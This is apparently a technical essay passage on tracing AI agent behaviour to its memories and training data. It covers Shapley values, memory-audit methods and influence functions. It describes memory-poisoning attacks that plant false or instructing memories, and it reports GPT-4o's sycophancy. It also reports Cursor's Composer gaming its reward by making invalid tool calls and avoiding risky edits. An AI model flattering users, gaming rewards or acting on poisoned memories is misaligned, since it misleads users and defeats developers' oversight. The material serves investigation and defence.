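With $K$ memories there are $K!$ orders. Write $P_i$ for the memories that come before memory $i$ in an order. Its Shapley value is

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{K!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i) \right].$$

An exact calculation needs the outcome for every possible subset, and 20 memories have about a million subsets, so researchers sample instead. They shuffle the memories, start from an empty context and add the memories one at a time, running the agent at each stage and recording how much the outcome changes. They repeat this for many random orders and average each memory's changes.

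For Shapley values, testing one order of 20 memories takes 21 runs. If the outcome is close to a coin flip, about 200 orders give a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points for each memory, or 4,200 runs in total. Leave-one-out testing with the same margin takes about 200 runs with all memories present and 200 without each memory, also 4,200 in total. Shapley values need many more runs only when the agent behaves predictably, because leave-one-out testing then needs just one run per memory.

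Redundant memories take more runs to measure, however. If ten notes are each enough to cause an attack, each gets a Shapley value of only 0.1, which is barely distinguishable from zero when the margin of error is 10 percentage points. Instead of adding runs, an investigator can group notes with the same meaning and remove each group as a unit.

Shah's software samples orders of the steps in an agent's run in this way. It uses each random order and its reverse, so a step that comes early in one comes late in the other. It also reruns the agent whenever a subset comes up again. Reusing the old result would save runs, but it would repeat any error in that result, and the repeated values would look like agreement.

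Shah tested the software on an artificial process of three steps in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. They added up to 0.909, compared with a theoretical total of 0.91.

The total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong in 30% of fresh attempts, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The exact answers can then be worked out:

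| Steps held at their original, bad choice | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

$$\varphi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455.$$

The estimates are close to this. The leave-one-out effects would be 0.7 each and add up to 1.4, well above the true total. The match between 0.909 and 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks. The changes along any order must add up to the difference between its start and end, so a method that divided the credit wrongly could still get the total right. The nearly equal split is better evidence, although a process with three steps is a very easy test.

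### Redundant false memories

In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Shapley values on memories. They planted 1,115 false memories in 745 test cases drawn from ten long conversations, and an agent built on Kimi-k2.6 answered questions about the conversations. MeClear estimates each retrieved memory's Shapley value from 16 random orders of the memories. It then hides the most harmful memory, then the two most harmful, and so on, checking each time whether the agent answers correctly. It chooses the smallest set whose removal from view gives the greatest improvement. The hidden memories stay in the store because a memory that harms one answer may be useful for another.

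The table shows how often hiding memories repaired the answer:

| False memories planted | Cases | Leave-one-out | MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 375 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Two, either of which is enough | 285 | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Two that do harm jointly | 85 | about 92% | 91.8% |

The leave-one-out figure in the bottom row follows from the method's overall repair rate of 56.8%. Almost all of MeClear's advantage comes from the redundant pairs, as the two-memory calculation predicts. When two memories do harm only together, hiding either one is enough to repair the answer, so leave-one-out repaired these answers even though it never identified exactly the two planted memories.

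In one case with redundant memories, the agent was asked how someone's dogs reacted to snow. The dogs were confused, but two planted memories said in different words that they were excited. The agent scored 1 with neither false memory and 0 with one or both, so leave-one-out testing, which removes one memory at a time, found nothing to remove. MeClear gave the two memories values of −0.281 and −0.156 and hid both, and the agent then answered correctly.

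Yang and colleagues prove that if two memories each do the same damage $\Delta$, and both together do no more damage than one, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value of $-\Delta/2$, which would be −0.5 here. The estimates are much closer to zero, probably because the proof assumes that the damage is the same whatever else is in the context. A false memory can't spoil an answer that the agent would have got wrong anyway. If one true memory supplies the answer, a false memory does damage only when it comes after the true one and before the other false one. This happens in one of the six orders of the three memories, so the Shapley value is −1/6, or about −0.17. With 16 sampled orders, the standard error is about 0.09, so both estimates are consistent with this value.

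Sixteen orders are too few for reliable values in general. The error bound that Yang and colleagues derive is

$$P(\text{largest error} \ge \varepsilon) \le 2K e^{-L\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where $L$ is the number of orders. For five memories and 16 orders, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that every error is below about 0.8. Actual errors will usually be much smaller, and MeClear's final check catches some of them, because it keeps a removal only if the agent then answers correctly.

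MeClear repaired 5 percentage points more answers than ProxySPEX, an existing method that searches for interactions, but it identified exactly the planted memories less often (47.0% of cases, compared with 54.2%). It often hid some harmless memories along with the false ones. This may not matter to an owner who only needs a working agent, but it should matter to someone assigning blame for an attack.

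Someone who cares only about what produced a decision can also skip the division of credit. *Beyond Marginal Influence* (2026) looks for a small set of memories that is enough to reproduce the decision the agent made with its full memory. Its search adapts delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink a failing test by removing parts of it and keeping each removal that preserves the failure. If either of two memories is enough, the search ends with one of them. That memory is a sufficient cause, but the agent's owner can't assume that deleting it will stop the behaviour.

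### When many memories support the same behaviour

In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which an attacker has planted many memories through ordinary conversation. In their question-answering task, the planted memories contained instructions to shift the letter of the agent's answer whenever a question contained "food". In their shopping task, the memories led the agent to buy one company's product whenever a customer wanted a toothbrush.

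MemAudit looks for the responsible memories after the harm has happened. It removes each retrieved memory in turn, replays the event and records how much the harm falls. It combines this leave-one-out score with an anomaly score, which measures how much a memory contradicts others on similar subjects. It then deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

With the replay score alone, between 28% and 48% of attacks still succeeded after the deletions, compared with 50% to 83% before. The anomaly score alone did about as well. With both scores, no attacks succeeded in five of the six combinations of task and model, and 10% succeeded in the sixth. This result depends heavily on the weight of each score. Tan and colleagues gave the replay score a weight of 0.6. At 0.4 or 0.8, between 19% and 40% of attacks succeeded.

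MemAudit stops working once enough of the store is poisoned:

| Task | Share of memories poisoned | Attacks that succeed after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20% | 0–10% |
| Questions | 25% | 40–70% |
| Questions | 50% | 90–100% |
| Shopping | 15% | 0% |
| Shopping | 24% | 80–87% |
| Shopping | 63% | 97–100% |

The top row gives a range because Tan and colleagues report two figures for DeepSeek, 0% and 10%. In the shopping task, an audit at 24% was no better than no audit, because 80% to 83% of attacks had already succeeded. The models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, are now old, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to newer ones.

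Tan and colleagues attribute the failure to the poisoned memories supporting one another, so that removing one leaves others that produce the same behaviour. In the shopping task, the agent also searches its memory again after each removal, so another poisoned memory can take the removed one's place. The anomaly score also fails, because the poisoned memories are consistent with one another and so no longer stand out. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring the whole store to an earlier version in such cases.

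Shapley values would help with the first problem if the investigator kept the set of retrieved memories fixed, as MeClear does. Some sampled subsets would then contain only one poisoned memory, so its effect would be visible. Tan and colleagues did not test this.

Value drift probably looks more like the heavily poisoned store. An agent that has grown hostile over several weeks may have written dozens of similarly hostile notes, each influenced by the ones before it. Leave-one-out testing is likely to show that no single note matters, and there may be no contradictions for an anomaly score to detect.

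### A memory has no fixed effect

The effect of a memory depends on what else is in the context. *MemCredit* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a memory's credit only relative to a particular set of other memories:

$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

The leave-one-out effect is the special case in which $S$ contains everything else the agent could see. *MemCredit* estimates a memory's credit in contexts ranging from one that contains only that memory to one that is nearly full, and doesn't average the estimates into a single score. Separate estimates are useful to an agent choosing memories for its next step. They are also useful in an investigation, because the Shapley average includes many contexts that the agent never encountered.

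A memory's credit also depends on the task. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how 60 memories of visited web pages affected a model's answers to factual questions. Each comparison added one memory to the same four unrelated pages. A memory raised the score by 0.33 more on questions whose answer it contained than on similar questions whose answer it lacked. Moving the memory to another position in the context changed its label (helpful, neutral or harmful) in 10% of cases.

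A memory can help with one task and hurt with another even when there is no interaction between memory and task. In a simulation from the same study, the effects of memories and tasks were additive, yet between 53.5% and 92% of memories helped with some tasks and hurt with others. In that model, some tasks go worse with almost any memory added, so a slightly useful memory appears harmful on those tasks.

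### Can usage logs replace replays?

A deployed agent can record which memories it retrieved in each episode and how the episode went. Estimating each memory's effect from these records would save thousands of replays. Several memory systems already try this when deciding which memories to keep.

One obstacle is that a memory's effect can't be estimated unless it is sometimes in the context and sometimes not. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, write a memory's effect on a given query as the product of two quantities:

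$$\text{effect of storing it} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times \text{effect once retrieved}.$$

If the agent never retrieves a memory, the product is zero however much the memory would have mattered, so estimates based on the log make it look useless. This happened to 54% of the memories needed to answer questions on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, and to 67% on LoCoMo, the set of conversations that MeClear used. To fix this, Behnam and Wang fill a few places in the context with randomly chosen memories. This raised the chance that a needed memory scored higher than an unneeded one from 54% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

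MJ Rathbun's character file is in the context on every turn, so unless the file changes, every episode in the log includes the line "Don't stand down". Nobody could separate the line's effect from the agent's ordinary behaviour using the log, however long it is.

In logs, unlike in replays, the effect of a memory is also mixed up with the reasons for retrieving it. An agent might retrieve a note about hostile maintainers only after a rejection, and attack only after rejections. The note would then appear alongside every attack even if it had no effect.

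### Why retrieving a fixed number of memories hides their values

Many agents retrieve the same number of memories, $k$, for every query. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that the log of such an agent can't determine the Shapley value of any memory, however many episodes it contains.

Behnam's example has four memories and six episodes, one for each possible pair. Six outcomes look like enough to work out four values. Suppose that effects simply add up, so an episode's attack rate is a baseline (the rate with no memories) plus the values of the two memories retrieved. With invented numbers, here are two explanations of the same log:

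| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 40% |
| Value of A | +30 | +20 |
| Value of B | +10 | 0 |
| Value of C | 0 | −10 |
| Value of D | 0 | −10 |
| Attack rate with A and B | 60% | 60% |
| With A and C, or A and D | 50% | 50% |
| With B and C, or B and D | 30% | 30% |
| With C and D | 20% | 20% |

Both explanations predict the same attack rates. Under explanation 1, B causes attacks and C has no effect. Under explanation 2, B has no effect and C prevents attacks. Repeating the six episodes, however many times, therefore wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

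In general, one can lower every memory's value by any amount $s$ and raise the baseline by $ks$. Each episode contains exactly $k$ memories, so the changes cancel:

$$(b + ks) + \sum_{i \in S}(\varphi_i - s) = b + \sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i.$$

The cancellation fails once the number of memories varies. An episode with only B would have an attack rate of 30% under explanation 1 and 40% under explanation 2. Behnam adds one episode with a single memory and one with three, which is enough to determine all four values. The proof also covers memories that interact.

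Despite the theorem, investigators can still use the log to compare suspect memories with neutral ones. In the example, A's value exceeds B's by 20 points under both explanations, so the log determines what would happen if the agent retrieved A instead of B. If B is a neutral memory, that is the comparison an investigator should want anyway. The log can't determine the effect of A compared with an empty place.

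If the agent always retrieves certain memories together, the log shows only their combined value, and no calculation can divide that value between them or even find how much their individual values differ.

Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none determined the value of any individual memory. This follows from the theorem, because each benchmark retrieves a fixed number of memories within each context. Twelve of the 14 also give each question, document or conversation its own store. When a question has its own store and an agent answers it only once, the log can determine the value of at most one memory in that store, even if the number retrieved varies. Standard fitting methods always return values, even from logs like these, but the values depend partly on the method's default choices, and nothing in the output shows this.

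### LEDGER and its cost

Varying only the number of retrieved memories is not enough to determine each memory's value. Behnam pooled the memories of 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from several paragraphs, and asked an agent each question 24 times. The agent retrieved the three, five or eight most relevant memories each time. Only 0.1% of the 2,971 memories had values that could be determined from the log. The top three memories for a question are always among the top five, so the agent retrieves the most relevant memory every time, and its effect is hard to separate from the baseline.

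Behnam's method, LEDGER, also reserves some retrieval slots for relevant memories that the agent has rarely retrieved. For each query, it takes the 20 most similar memories, fills about 40% of the slots with the least used of them, and fills the rest with the most similar. This raised the share of memories with a determined value to 79.7%. LEDGER estimates these values with confidence intervals and reports the others as undetermined. It also treats memories with identical retrieval histories as one unit. In a smaller test, this raised the determined share from 81.5% of memories to 99.2% of units.

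The effect on accuracy depends on how good the ordinary retrieval was:

| Benchmark | Needed memories that ordinary retrieval finds | Change in accuracy with LEDGER |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93% | −2.6 points |
| LongMemEval | 46% | +0.8 points (could be chance) |
| LoCoMo | 24% | +2.7 points |

On HotpotQA, LEDGER lost 6.9 points on questions for which ordinary retrieval had already found every memory the agent needed, because it sometimes pushed one of them out. It gained 0.7 points on the remaining questions. These figures exclude the accuracy lost by pooling the memories in one store. On LongMemEval, pooling alone lowered accuracy by 15.7 points compared with giving each question its own store.

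Losing a little accuracy is reasonable if it reveals what an agent's memories do, but LEDGER is less useful for investigating an incident. It has to be running before the incident, because it changes which memories the agent retrieves. Few deployed agents get the same question 24 times. Even when a memory's value is determined, the estimate can be imprecise. The average memory in the HotpotQA log appeared about 13 times, so if successes and failures are about equally common, its estimated value has a standard error of at least 14 percentage points.

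The 79.7% figure also depends on the assumption that the memories' effects add up. Redundant notes violate this assumption, and checking for them requires estimating an interaction for each pair of memories. The 2,971 memories form about 4.4 million pairs, far too many to estimate from a log of 7,200 episodes. An investigator can use a log to choose which notes to suspect, but needs replays to find out whether two of them could each have caused the attack on its own.

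## How is a change in the weights traced to the inputs that caused it?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. The update had changed the model's weights, so an investigator would have to work out which training data or training rules had produced the change. Hiding a note from the model or editing a log would not reveal the cause.

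### What OpenAI said about user feedback

OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and of fresher data.

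OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

This is plausible, but OpenAI gave little evidence for it. The return to normal after the rollback shows that the update as a whole was responsible, but OpenAI did not report training a version without the ratings and with everything else unchanged. Its launch process also had no test for flattery, so each change could look good alone even if the ratings by themselves made the model more flattering. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Such trials measure, among other things, the share of thumbs-up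 ratings, which a flattering model would raise.

A causal test would have started from the weights before the update and trained a version with each combination of the three named changes. That makes eight versions, each trained with several random seeds. OpenAI could then have counted flattering answers to a fixed set of prompts. With invented numbers, and with the memory and data changes treated as one, the results might be:

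| Changes included | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Ratings only | 8% |
| Memory and fresher data only | 7% |
| All three | 30% |

The interaction is 30 − 8 − 7 + 5 = 20 percentage points, which would support OpenAI's explanation. If the ratings-only version had scored 28%, the ratings would have been enough on their own. Neither result would show which users or conversations mattered.

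### A habit traced to one reward

OpenAI had more evidence in a later case. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

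That comparison alone is weak evidence about training, because the personality's prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI therefore compared outputs the model produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the personality rewarded for it.

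Later models could also learn the habit from text that earlier models had written. OpenAI found the two words in many examples in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample responses.

This is a good circumstantial case, since OpenAI found a reward that favoured the habit and a way for it to spread. But something else in the training could have raised mentions with and without the prompt. Mentions by GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but that only took the prompt out of use and did not change the weights. The decisive test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and count the mentions of goblins, and OpenAI reported no such run. For later training it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, so if a later model lacked the habit, we couldn't tell which step had worked.

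Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5 and found no definitive root cause.

### Models that learn from their users

ChatGPT's user ratings went into occasional updates, and GPT-4o had five major ones in its first year. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has described a much faster cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live interactions with users. Daily Dose of DS dates this account to March 2026.

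Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the method reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function never penalised it for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

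No single conversation caused either trick. The broken calls are especially hard to trace by searching the training data, because they were caused partly by examples missing from that data.

If Cursor keeps its frequent checkpoints, it can run the same tests on each one to find the five-hour window in which a behaviour appeared. But that window contains billions of tokens, so narrowing the search requires training data attribution. Most of the basic attribution methods predate 2025, and recent work has mainly reduced the compute they need and extended them to broader kinds of behaviour.

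### Retraining without the input

The reference standard is to retrain the model without the input and compare the two models. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, did this with a small model trained on 2 million tokens of literature. For each of four sentences the model had generated, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 training passages that seemed most responsible, trained a new model from scratch, and measured how much less likely the sentence became. They tested four ways of choosing the passages, which comes to about 48 training runs.

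For a deployed model, an investigator can usually start from the checkpoint before the suspect update and repeat only the update. This takes far less computing than training the model from scratch, but still too much to do for every conversation. Two training runs on the same data also end with different weights if their random seeds differ, and this difference will usually be far larger than the effect of one conversation among a million. Investigators therefore have to remove groups of conversations and repeat each run several times.

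Unlike most of the other methods, retraining doesn't require access to the weights. A company that has fine-tuned another developer's model through an online service can pay for a second run that leaves out some of the company's data.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how removing a training example would change a model. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in statistics in 1974, and other researchers applied it to neural networks in 2017 and to large language models in 2023. The derivation below follows *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025).

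Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $L(z, \theta)$ for its loss on a training example $z$, which measures how badly it predicts that example. Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ examples, $R(\theta)$, as small as possible. At the lowest point the slope is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0.$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each weight. Now give the example $z$ a little extra importance, $\epsilon$. The weights move to a new lowest point $\theta_\epsilon$, where

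$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Write $\Delta = \theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ for the small change in the weights. Over a short distance, the gradient of the average loss changes at a nearly constant rate. The Hessian $H$ is a table of these rates, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Since the gradient was zero at $\hat\theta$, it is about $H\Delta$ at the new point. The gradient for $z$ also changes slightly, but multiplying that change by $\epsilon$ makes it small enough to ignore. This leaves

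$$H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The two minus signs cancel:

$$\Delta_{\text{removal}} \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The last step goes from weights to behaviour. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be any smooth measure of what the model does, such as its tendency to flatter. The estimated change in behaviour when $z$ is absent is

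$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

If $\phi$ measures flattery, a negative result means that removing the example would make the model less flattering, so the example had encouraged flattery.

A model with only one weight shows how the formula works. Suppose there are 100 points with a mean of 0, and one of them is at 10. Let the model's single weight be its guess at the mean, with a loss of $\tfrac12(x - \theta)^2$ for a point at $x$. Removing the point at 10 leaves 99 points that add up to −10, so the new mean is

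$$-10/99 = -0.101.$$

For the influence function, the gradient at the original mean is $\theta - x = 0 - 10 = -10$, and the Hessian is 1. The estimate is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{100} \times 1 \times (-10) = -0.100.$$

The formula has a small error because it approximates a curve with a straight line. Giving the point extra importance $\epsilon$ moves the mean to $10\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, and the formula uses only the slope of this curve at $\epsilon = 0$.

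### Making the formula affordable

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Language model training usually stops before then, so the Hessian can be impossible to invert or can give very unstable results. Researchers replace the Hessian with a more stable approximation called the Gauss–Newton matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal, a step called damping.

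The size of the table is a harder problem, because a model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Zhu and Cangelosi describe two solutions. LiSSA approaches the answer through repeated small corrections, often thousands of them, without ever writing the table down. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its table with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a table of about 280 trillion entries with two of about 17 million each.

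After this step, an investigator can calculate $H^{-1}\nabla\phi$ once for each behaviour. To score a training example, the investigator then computes the example's gradient and multiplies it by this vector. The investigator needs the weights, the training examples and the exact loss the developer used.

Gradient-similarity methods leave out the Hessian altogether and score each example by

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

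This measures what one small training step on $z$ would do to the behaviour. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these scores at several checkpoints, so it can detect an example that mattered early in training but made little difference by the end. It takes less computation than an influence function but ignores how other training examples strengthen or counteract the effect.

The gradients are very large, because each one has an entry for every weight. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that they are also noisy, since the effect of one example is spread thinly over billions of weights. They instead use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. For each example, they record the activations at the end of the prompt and the gradient that shows how the activations at the start of the response should change. They then compare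 this record with the one for the bad output. The records are small enough to store for a large dataset. But similar examples can have different effects on training, so this method mainly finds examples that might have caused the bad output.

Berdoz and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from the suspicious output back to the training passages. They train one copy of the model on the output and another against it, for ten steps each, then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. This avoids computing a gradient for each training passage, which saves a lot of computation. However, their score ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't distinguish passages that encouraged the output from those that discouraged it.

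### Learning from many retrainings

Datamodels, introduced in 2022, use retraining more economically. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, measures the behaviour of each one, and fits a simple model to the results:

$$\phi(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i.$$

Here $S$ is the subset, $b$ is a baseline and $\tau_i$ is the estimated contribution of input $i$. Researchers can then use the same trained models to study any behaviour, including one that nobody had thought of when training them.

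The equation has the same form as the one for memories in a retrieval log, so researchers who want absolute contributions again have to vary the size of the subsets.

Tracing a change in the weights by retraining takes hundreds or thousands of training runs when the inputs are thousands of separate conversations. It becomes practical if the inputs form a few large groups. A developer could divide the feedback behind an update into eight blocks, for example by country or type of task, and train on all 256 combinations. If the blocks' effects roughly add up, a few dozen runs would be enough. TRAK, a method from 2023, avoids most of the retraining by training a small number of models and using a simplified approximation of the network around each one.

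### Differentiating through the training run

The influence function starts from the end of training and assumes that the model got there by finding the lowest point. Another family of methods follows the run step by step. Suppose each step moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient. If example $z$ had a little extra importance $\epsilon$, the change in the weights would develop as

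$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_t - \eta\,\epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta_t),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. The last term applies only at steps that use $z$, and the first shows how later training shrinks or enlarges a change that has already happened.

The 100 points show the difference. Suppose training starts with a guess of 0, uses a learning rate of 0.1 and stops after ten steps. To remove the point at 10, set $\epsilon = -0.01$. Its gradient is −10, so each step gives

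$$\Delta_{t+1} = 0.9\,\Delta_t - 0.01.$$

After ten steps the change is −0.065. Retraining for ten steps without the point gives −0.066, while the influence function still gives −0.100, because it estimates where the weights would settle if training continued.

Working backwards through every step of a large training run takes more computation than the run itself. SOURCE, from 2024, reduces this computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. MAGIC, from 2025, calculates the derivative exactly for one run by replaying it. These methods suit a model that a developer updates in stages, because they account for when each input entered training.

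| Method | Main cost | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the input | At least one training run for each input or group | The data and a way to repeat the training |
| Influence function | An approximate inverse Hessian, then a gradient for each example | Final weights, data and loss |
| Gradient similarity | A gradient for each example at each checkpoint used | Weights or checkpoints, data and loss |
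| Datamodels | Dozens to thousands of training runs, reusable for any behaviour | The data and a way to repeat the training |
| Differentiating through training | More than the original run if exact, much less with SOURCE | Checkpoints, data, order of training and settings |

Estimates that need less compute than retraining vary widely in how closely they match its results. Outsiders could not use any of these methods on a closed model such as GPT-4o, because OpenAI keeps both the weights and the training data private.

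### Asking about a value instead of an answer

Data attribution is usually used to find which training examples made a model give one particular answer. This is too narrow for tracing a value, because a model can flatter a user in thousands of ways, and the examples that best explain one flattering answer about poetry may be about poetry rather than flattery.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Concept Influence* with a model they fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and malicious opinions. When they asked it how to get revenge, it gave a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. A standard influence function attributed this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

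One solution is to choose a better measure of behaviour. Someone investigating flattery could write many prompts $x_j$ on different subjects, each with a flattering answer $f_j$ and a candid answer $c_j$ of similar length, and use

$$\phi(\theta) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left[\log p_\theta(f_j \mid x_j) - \log p_\theta(c_j \mid x_j)\right].$$

This value rises when the model assigns more probability to flattering answers, relative to the alternatives, across the set of $m$ prompts. Comparing two answers to the same prompt also cancels much of the effect of subject matter, because a model that had only learned more about poetry would assign a higher probability to both answers about a poem.

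Kowal and colleagues use an internal direction instead. At any layer, a model's activations form a long list of numbers. Earlier researchers had found directions in this space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. One can look for such a direction by comparing the model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it doesn't. Write $v$ for the direction and $a(x; \theta)$ for the activations on input $x$. The strength of the trait is then

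$$f_v(x; \theta) = v^\top a(x; \theta).$$

Concept Influence puts this measure in place of $\phi$ in the influence function. The estimated change in the trait when example $z$ is absent becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f_v(x; \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The method still takes a test prompt $x$, because the same change in the weights can affect the activations differently on different inputs. Its main advantage is that an investigator can define the trait before looking at any training data.

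Kowal and colleagues also derive two faster approximations. Projection difference takes the prompt from a training example and compares the activations on the example's response with those on the response the model would have given anyway:

$$v^\top \left[a(\text{training response}) - a(\text{model's own response})\right].$$

Vector filter leaves out the second term and measures only how strongly the training response shows the trait. It can flag a flattering example that would teach the model nothing, because the model already responds in that way. They timed each method on 1,000 examples, and the last column extends their times to a larger set:

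| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | A million examples at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 13.5 days |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds | 13.4 days |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 16 hours |

The first two times exclude the work of approximating the inverse Hessian.

How far an internal direction can be trusted depends on the evidence that it tracks the trait. A direction for flattery might partly track politeness, and the search would then return polite conversations. Retraining can also change how the model represents a trait, so a direction from the old checkpoint may fit the new one badly. It makes sense to measure behaviour too, and to trust the result more if both measures identify the same conversations.

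### Ratings need a different score

Kowal and colleagues studied models that learn by imitating sample responses. In reinforcement learning from user ratings, the model writes the responses itself, and the ratings determine what it learns from them. Projection difference would then be close to zero on average, even if the ratings strongly favoured flattery.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a conversation with prompt $x$ and response $y$ changes the weights by

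$$\eta A \,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The number $A$ is positive if the reward was better than expected and negative if it was worse. To a first approximation, the conversation changes the trait by

$$\eta A \,\nabla f_v^\top \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A thumbs-up for a flattering answer makes the model more flattering, and a thumbs-down for a candid answer can have the same effect. An investigator who searched the GPT-4o data only for flattering responses would miss every candid answer that users had given a thumbs-down.

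The same formula can estimate the effect of examples that the developer discarded. Given Composer's invalid tool calls and the bad scores they would have received, it would estimate how much including them in training would have discouraged the trick. This would require someone to have kept the discarded examples and to suspect that leaving them out mattered.

### Scoring conversations and users

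An investigator who wants to know whose interactions changed a model has to combine the scores of many training examples. The simplest approach is to add them up for each conversation or user:

$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_{z \in u} \text{score}(z).$$

The choice of unit, such as a conversation or a user, affects which source appears most responsible. Suppose one user has 400 conversations that each shift the trait by 0.002, and another has a single conversation that shifts it by 0.05 (invented numbers). The second user's conversation ranks first among conversations, but the first user ranks first among users, with a total of 0.8 against 0.05. Someone who looks only at the most influential conversations could miss a persistent user whose small effects add up, and such a user is the more likely source of gradual drift.

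Adding up scores becomes less accurate as more points are removed. If 20 of the 100 points were at 10 and the overall mean was still 0, removing all 20 would shift the mean to −200/80 = −2.5, but the 20 separate estimates add up to only −2.0.

Kowal and colleagues group examples by content using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one subject or style. They put an example in a feature's group if the feature's activation passes a threshold, then add up the influence of the examples in each group. For the revenge question, the highest-scoring groups under Concept Influence concerned subjects such as historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Such groups can show what kind of material changed the model, even when no single user contributed much of it.

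In a long conversation, the passage that mattered may be only a few words long. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that averaging over a whole document obscures such passages. They recommend scoring each token separately and averaging only the highest scores.

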